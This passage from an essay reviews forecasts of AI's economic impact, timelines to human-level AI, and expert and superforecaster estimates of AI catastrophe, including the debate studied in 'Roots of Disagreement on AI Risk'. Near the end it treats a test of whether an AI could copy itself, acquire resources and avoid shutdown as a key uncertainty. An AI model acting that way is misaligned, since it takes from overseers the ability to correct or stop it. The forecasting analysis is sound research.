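| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The surveyed economists disagreed far more about AI's economic effects than about AI progress. An economist at the 25th percentile gave rapid progress a 7% chance, and one at the 75th gave it 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. But when told to assume rapid progress, the middle half of economists still forecast growth ranging from 3.0% to 4.5%.

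This is good evidence about these 69 economists, but it doesn't refute Cunningham. About two thirds of the disagreement over growth within a scenario comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, so much of it isn't about extremely capable AI. Two people who both assume "rapid progress" may also imagine different machines. Karger and colleagues found that when respondents departed from the scenario description, they most often assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, but think this had a limited effect on the result.

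Cunningham also argues that human-level AI in the near future is hard to reconcile with modest growth. If a machine can do any job for less than a worker's wage, firms can expand by buying machines, and the number of people no longer limits output.

The weak-link model helps show how serious this objection is. With tight bottlenecks, perfect automation of all cognitive work raises output by about 19%, which adds 0.9 percentage points of growth a year if spread over 20 years. This is almost exactly what the economists expect from rapid progress. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that outperform people at physical work. If machines took over 95% of tasks, weighted by cost, the same model would give a 3.6-fold increase in output, or more than six extra points a year for 20 years.

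The economists' forecast for the late 2020s is easy to defend, because abilities that arrive at the end of 2030 can hardly raise growth before then. Their forecast for the late 2040s is harder to defend, because it requires firms to leave most of the robots' abilities unused for 15 years or more, or laws and shortages to limit their use. Electricity took at least that long to spread, so slow adoption is possible. But machines that could build and install other machines would remove some of the delays that electricity faced, and economists who still expect long delays should explain which ones would remain.

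### When human-level AI might arrive

The strength of Cunningham's objection depends on how soon such machines arrive. Recent forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different machines.

In July 2026, the community median on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which must pass tests that include a conversation, an exam and a video game. The median was October 2032 for the first "general" AI, which must also assemble a complicated model car. Three *AI 2027* authors gave their own medians for strong AGI in November 2025.

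In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100.

| Forecasters | What has to arrive | Median date |
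|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Three *AI 2027* authors | AI that can do virtually everything people can | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI, including robotics | 2032 |
| The Institute's superforecasters | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the last two rows assume arrival before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%.

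Forecasts can depend on a question's wording even when the definitions seem equivalent. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the answers should have been close. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for outperforming people at every task was 2060. Forecasts that move 13 years in one year, and 69 years when the question changes slightly, can't support confident plans for a particular decade.

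The Institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This matches the earlier errors on mathematics. Benchmark results are weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, since a system can do very well on benchmarks and still fail at ordinary work.

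### Forecasts of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament included direct questions about the worst outcomes. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally read other teams' arguments. The table gives the median probabilities for events by 2100. For the AI and nuclear questions, "experts" means specialists in the relevant danger.

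| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear catastrophe, the danger with the longest history, where their forecasts differed by a factor of about two. They differed by a factor of about eight on extinction from AI. These forecasts are four years old and predate ChatGPT's release, so they are better evidence of how people reason about such risks than of what they believe today.

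In 2025 the Institute scored the tournament's short-range forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who had scored well were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had scored badly. So far the record gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

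### Why long debate changed so few minds

Some of the tournament's organisers suspected that participants hadn't argued for long enough, or with the right people. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an eight-week project. Participants read background material, questioned experts and debated one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

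The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, the two sides understood each other's arguments reasonably well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

Both groups put the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics saw about a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or widespread misery, within a thousand years, compared with about 40% for the worried group. The groups nearly agreed on *p*, the chance that the technology arrives, but disagreed greatly on *q*, the chance that it then ends in catastrophe this century.

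The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people respond to dangers as they appear, and that anyone who predicts something unprecedented should provide strong evidence. The worried group thought that a machine more capable than people would be so unlike earlier inventions that the history of those inventions was a poor guide. An argument about how AI systems learn their goals does little to settle which starting point is right.

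The groups can also stay far apart because they start from very different probabilities, even if both respond correctly to the same evidence. Suppose both see evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who started at 20% should move to 43%, while someone who started at 0.12% should move to 0.36%, which doubles the gap between them in percentage points. The sceptic would need about five independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach the worried person's original 20%.

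Participants looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between the two sides' views. The most useful was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, because most of the sceptics' doubts concerned what would happen afterwards, including whether people would notice the danger and stop it.

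Each side also had a reason to discount the other's expertise. People who study extinction from AI often chose the subject because they were already worried about it. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions that usually resolved within a year or so, such as elections and conflicts, where assuming that little will change tends to produce accurate forecasts. The same assumption would work in a century without a catastrophe but would not help them foresee one.
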